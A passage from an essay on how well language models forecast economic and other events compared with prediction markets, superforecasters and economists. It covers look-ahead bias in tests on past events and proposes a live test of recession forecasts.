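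Newer models seem able to match a prediction market's accuracy without seeing its prices. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked eight models 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, such as whether the first estimate of British economic growth in the second quarter would exceed 0.6%. The models could search news and web pages from before that date, but the search tool blocked known prediction-market sites. On the 54 questions that matched a Polymarket contract, six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, were about as accurate as the market. Without search, all eight did worse than the market.

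Even the best models left most of the uncertainty unresolved. GPT-6 Astra had the highest skill score over the full set of 287 questions, about 0.31 measured against always answering 50%, which is an easy baseline. On about a quarter of the questions, the models on average did worse than that baseline, with or without search.

Interest rates offer the clearest economic comparison of models, markets and people. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times tested an AI system on the Federal Reserve's decisions since November 2024 and found it as accurate as the market. The system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites another Financial Times article, which found superforecasters 30% more accurate than futures prices in 2024 and 2025. Good Judgment has an interest in publicising both results, and the samples are small because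 the Federal Reserve makes only about eight scheduled decisions a year. But the newspaper did the analysis, and the superforecasters' result is the best sign that some people can still improve on market prices where the AI system did not.

### Why past events are a poor test

The Financial Times and Wang and colleagues asked models about events that had already happened. This gives quick results but risks look-ahead bias, because information about the outcomes can reach the models in several ways.

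The simplest way a model can already know an outcome is through its training. A model trained on accounts of the 2008 financial crisis cannot forecast it, and telling the model to forget does not work well. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which pretending not to know the outcome left a 52% gap in Brier scores.

Searching the web can also reveal the answer. An old news page may show today's headlines beside the article, and a search engine may rank a page highly because of later events. Wang and colleagues therefore had a second AI system check every web page for later information, and it withheld 16% of them. They also ran the test with only an archive of pages collected before 1 July, which could not contain later news. With the archive alone, the improvement from searching was about four-fifths as large, so leaks probably explain little of their result.

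The choice of questions can also leak information. Someone who writes questions from news reports will ask about things that turned out to be newsworthy. Wang and colleagues describe a set in which more than 40% of the questions contained the answer before the researchers edited them. Developers can also try several versions of a system on old questions and publish the one that did best, which exaggerates its skill even if no outcome has leaked.

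Even careful researchers find it hard to ensure that a model has not already read about the events it is asked to forecast. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models, without search, on Polymarket questions settled after 30 June 2025, which it treated as unknown to the models. But by the paper's own list of dates, the training data of three of the four ended later than that, in one case in January 2026. Only Opus 4.1, whose data ended in March 2025, was certainly forecasting. Its skill score against a constant forecast of the average outcome was about 0.15. The paper found no improvement from one Claude version to the next, so the newer models do not seem to have gained much from anything they had read. The results are a poor guide to what a company could use, because the models could not search.

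These problems disappear if forecasters answer before the event and someone else keeps their answers. The Kickstarter study, ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests all work this way, so their results deserve more weight than a better score on old questions. Such tests are slow, though. Csaszar and colleagues' predictions were three months old when they published their results in February 2026, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6. A live test can show that a model was good enough at the time, but it will usually understate what the newest models can do.

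### The missing turning point

No live contest has yet tested language models on the start of an American recession. ForecastBench's superforecasters answered in July 2024, and the Metaculus contests began that year. The United States had no recession between then and the third quarter of 2026. The recessions of 2007–09 and 2020 are in every current model's training data, so they would not be a fair test.

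Models' errors on smaller questions suggest how they might fail at a turning point. Wang and colleagues examined questions that all or nearly all the models got wrong, and found that in some cases the published consensus was wrong too. Box-office forecasters, for example, had all overestimated a film's opening. The models retrieved those forecasts, relied on them and treated the few dissenting ones as unlikely extremes. Economists' consensus is also usually wrong before a recession. By April of the year before, economists had foreseen only five of 153 recessions. A model that gathers and weighs public forecasts would probably have missed most of the other 148 too.

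Executives have the same weakness, as their nearly unanimous fear of a recession in autumn 2022 showed, so this gives them no advantage. People with more independent views may do better. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, futures prices shifted to imply that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their minds, according to Good Judgment, and the Federal Reserve did raise rates again. That episode involved neither language models nor executives, and the superforecasters succeeded by recognising that a turn had not come.

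A proper test would cost little to start. The Conference Board already asks chief executives every quarter whether they expect a recession. If it asked them for a probability and put the same question to several language models on the same day, look-ahead bias could not affect the result. The test would be slow to finish, because American recessions have started only about once every seven years. Asking about many countries would produce results sooner. In the 63 countries where researchers checked economists' growth forecasts, output fell in 12% of years, so two years of forecasts would include about 15 recession years on average. But recessions tend to strike many countries at once. A test run during a worldwide slump might record 40 recessions, and a forecaster who foresaw the slump could get most of them right with a single good judgement.
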